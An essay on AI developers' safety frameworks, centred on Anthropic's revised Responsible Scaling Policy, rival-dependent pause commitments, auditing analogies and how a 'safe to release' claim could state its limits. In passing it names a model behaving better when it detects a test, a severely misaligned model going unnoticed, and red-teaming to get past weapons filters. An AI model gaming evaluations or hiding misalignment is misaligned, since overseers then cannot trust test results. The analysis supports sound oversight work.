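Part of the old promise still applies in Europe. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as Anthropic has, agree to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

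### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
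| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which some competitors are careless, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Karnofsky has described these commitments as a signal of the company's intentions and doubts that they solve the coordination problem.

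They became relevant in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, plausibly because of automation. For example, if better methods and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would fit two years of gains into one and make training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

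Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, it had judged in its system card, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic counts as having, or being about to have, a "highly capable" model. Even if it does, the first two commitments probably do not require a delay. The company says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so it has no clear lead. There is also no strong public evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk.

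Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The RSP did not clearly require either step, so a company can slow down without having promised to, but Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

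Other developers have their own clauses about rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

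OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old one because both start from a high standard and require a reason to lower it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and adds stronger safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because OpenAI's clause would then keep the stronger safeguards in place while Anthropic's would keep the weaker ones.

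### Candour or permission

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to favour it on balance. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They had never thought a real pause likely, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

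The company's non-binding goals have also produced some results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its rewards programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

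Critics see the revision as permission to take risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have been an obvious breach, unless Anthropic openly invoked the exception. Now the company can publicly report that the risk is high, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund share this worry, and fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a question of trust and examines how far Anthropic benefited from people who relied on its earlier promises.

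Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have got a different impression. Critics replied in the online discussion that followed that a company commits itself to little if it can rewrite a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could still be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document. Publishing it would give outsiders something to hold the company to, but he fears that conditions fixed in advance might prove badly chosen.

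A year earlier, three MIRI researchers, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, had argued in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that company policies claimed to cover too much. They reviewed the frameworks of five developers and inserted the qualifications they thought were missing. For example, where Anthropic called its safeguards appropriate for all its current models, they added "we believe". They found that the companies listed the dangers they could foresee and assumed the rest were small. None of the five stated how much risk it would accept after every safeguard was in place. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough.

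Collman and colleagues contrast this with older industries. Oil companies often keep a record of known risks, and managers must either approve a plan to reduce each one or formally accept it. The companies also use accident investigations to find risks they had missed. NASA often publishes numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

Version 3.4 addresses part of this complaint. Anthropic must now report the risk that remains after its safeguards, even if its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. But it does not have to give a number or name a level of risk at which it would stop. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout without the company knowing, and that if one were, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These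 claims are unusually frank for a company, but readers cannot tell whether "somewhat likely" means 55% or 80%.

Anthropic's admission is accurate, and it is more useful than a promise the company did not expect to keep. But the critics are right that it has very few consequences. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models are risky too, its board and the trust that elects part of the board must approve the report, but no finding about the level of risk requires them to refuse.

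### How auditors and engineers state limits

Financial auditors have standard categories for reporting that they could not fully support a company's accounts. The last column shows how an outside tester might apply them to a claim about AI safety.

| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The evidence supports the developer's claim |
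| Qualified | One part of the accounts is wrong or lacks evidence, but the rest is sound | The claim holds, except that nobody tested whether thieves could steal the weights |
| Adverse | The accounts are seriously wrong throughout | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| Disclaimer | The auditor has too little evidence to form any opinion | The testers could not establish what the model can do |

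A disclaimer, in which the tester declines to give an opinion, would suit many AI evaluations because it separates finding a danger from being unable to rule one out. In Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", for instance, tests cannot show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. An honest tester would issue a disclaimer in that case, and nobody could present it as a pass.

The effect of a bad audit opinion depends on who has to act on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally rejects annual accounts with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, so a listed company has to fix the problem. The Pentagon received a disclaimer every year from its first full audit in 2018 to 2025, and Congress continued to fund it.

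Engineers state the limits of a safety case by listing the assumptions its argument depends on. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The regulator must accept the argument before a platform can operate. If the argument assumes at most 200 people on board, for example, managers know they need a new assessment before adding more.

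A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the design fault that led to the fire. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a year without a disaster as proof that its safeguards work.

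### What "safe to release" could mean

If a company announces that its new model is "safe to release", readers cannot tell which dangers the company considered or what would change its conclusion. The table shows a more informative version of the claim, for a model kept on the company's own servers and those of its partners. The facts and figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | What the company would publish |
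|---|---|
| Risk covered | The model helps someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. New kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, harmful actions by the model itself and effects on employment are not covered |
| Actors bound | The company, the cloud providers that host the model, and customers under contract. Thieves and users of other companies' models are not bound |
| Evidence and date | From 1 to 20 October, outside testers made 30,000 varied attempts to get such help from the version now on sale. None succeeded |
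| Assumptions | Real attacks resemble the tests; the testers recognised harmful help when they saw it; the model did not behave better because it detected a test; the filters stay on; nobody has stolen the weights |
| What would void the claim | Someone finds a repeatable way past the filters; the company retrains the model or gives it new tools; someone steals the weights; or six months pass. The company must then block biology requests within 24 hours until it has new evidence |
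| Residual risk | Up to about a 1 in 200 chance each year that someone uses the model's help to make such a weapon |
| Who bears it | Mainly the public, because the company has $2 billion to pay claims and an attack could cost far more |

By the rule of three, 30,000 failed attempts limit the success rate to about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The company expects people to make 50,000 attempts a year and guesses that one in 1,000 of those who get help would go on to make a usable weapon. This gives

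50,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.005

or 1 in 200 a year.

Only the first of the three inputs comes from a test. If the company's guess about how many people would succeed in making a weapon is ten times too low, the risk rises to about 1 in 20. But once the company publishes its guess, a biologist or a police force can dispute it, which they couldn't do if the company had said only "safe". The calculation also makes the value of better evidence clearer. Three million clean attempts would cut the estimate to 1 in 20,000, if they resembled real attacks.

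The rewritten claim does not meet all four conditions of coverage.

- **Describing the risk:** The claim describes one danger precisely and names several that it leaves out.
- **Binding those who could cause it:** Contracts bind the company's partners and customers. Criminal law applies to a thief, but the company's promises do not.
- **Checking compliance:** A regulator could repeat the attempts and confirm that the filters are on. It could not confirm that the model treated the tests as real, so part of this gap is structural for now.
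- **Responding in time:** Blocking biology requests within 24 hours could work if the company notices the problem and obeys its own rule. A law could make the rule binding, so this gap is contingent. After a theft, however, blocking requests on the company's servers would not affect the stolen copy.

The company could not honestly publish the same table if it released the model's weights, because it would no longer control the filters. It would need evidence that the model was safe without filters and would stay safe after other people retrained it.

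### Attackers, lawsuits and excuses

A public list of untested dangers might show attackers where to look if it gives details, such as which viruses a filter fails to recognise. But the table above reveals very little by listing stolen weights as not covered, since any thief already knows that stealing a model avoids the company's filters. Companies can put sensitive details in a confidential version for regulators. Anthropic already has to disclose that it has removed material from a public risk report and share the full report with at least 200 employees.

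Zinner reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR, the outside evaluator, from publishing some forecasts about future models. The company's November decision relied on expectations of this kind, so the public cannot properly judge it.

Lawyers may object that admitting a 1 in 200 risk invites lawsuits, and they can cite a famous precedent. In a 1978 trial over a fire in a Ford Pinto, jurors learned that Ford had known the car's fuel tank was dangerous and that it could have reduced the danger cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A developer might conclude that it is safer not to estimate the risk at all.

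Silence also carries legal risks, because American securities law makes companies liable for misleading omissions in a prospectus. This gives them a reason to be frank with investors. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its prospectus that it had in the past recognised a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. Eight days later, it disclosed in the prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its safety policy page.

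Legislators could protect disclosure without protecting the company from paying for harm. American law already bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule could keep a developer's published risk estimate out of court. It would be much narrower than the immunity that some companies want in return for obeying AI laws. Amodei opposes that kind of immunity because he thinks AI needs both regulation and liability, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

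The hardest objection to answer is that a company could publish all its limits and then ignore them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say in that remark what evidence would persuade it. A law could require each developer to set a maximum residual risk before testing a model, and to get a regulator's consent before releasing a model that exceeds it. The developer would also have to state who, if anyone, is responsible for each danger its framework does not cover. If a government learned from this statement that nobody was protecting a model's weights against foreign spies, it could assign the job to a security agency or block the release.
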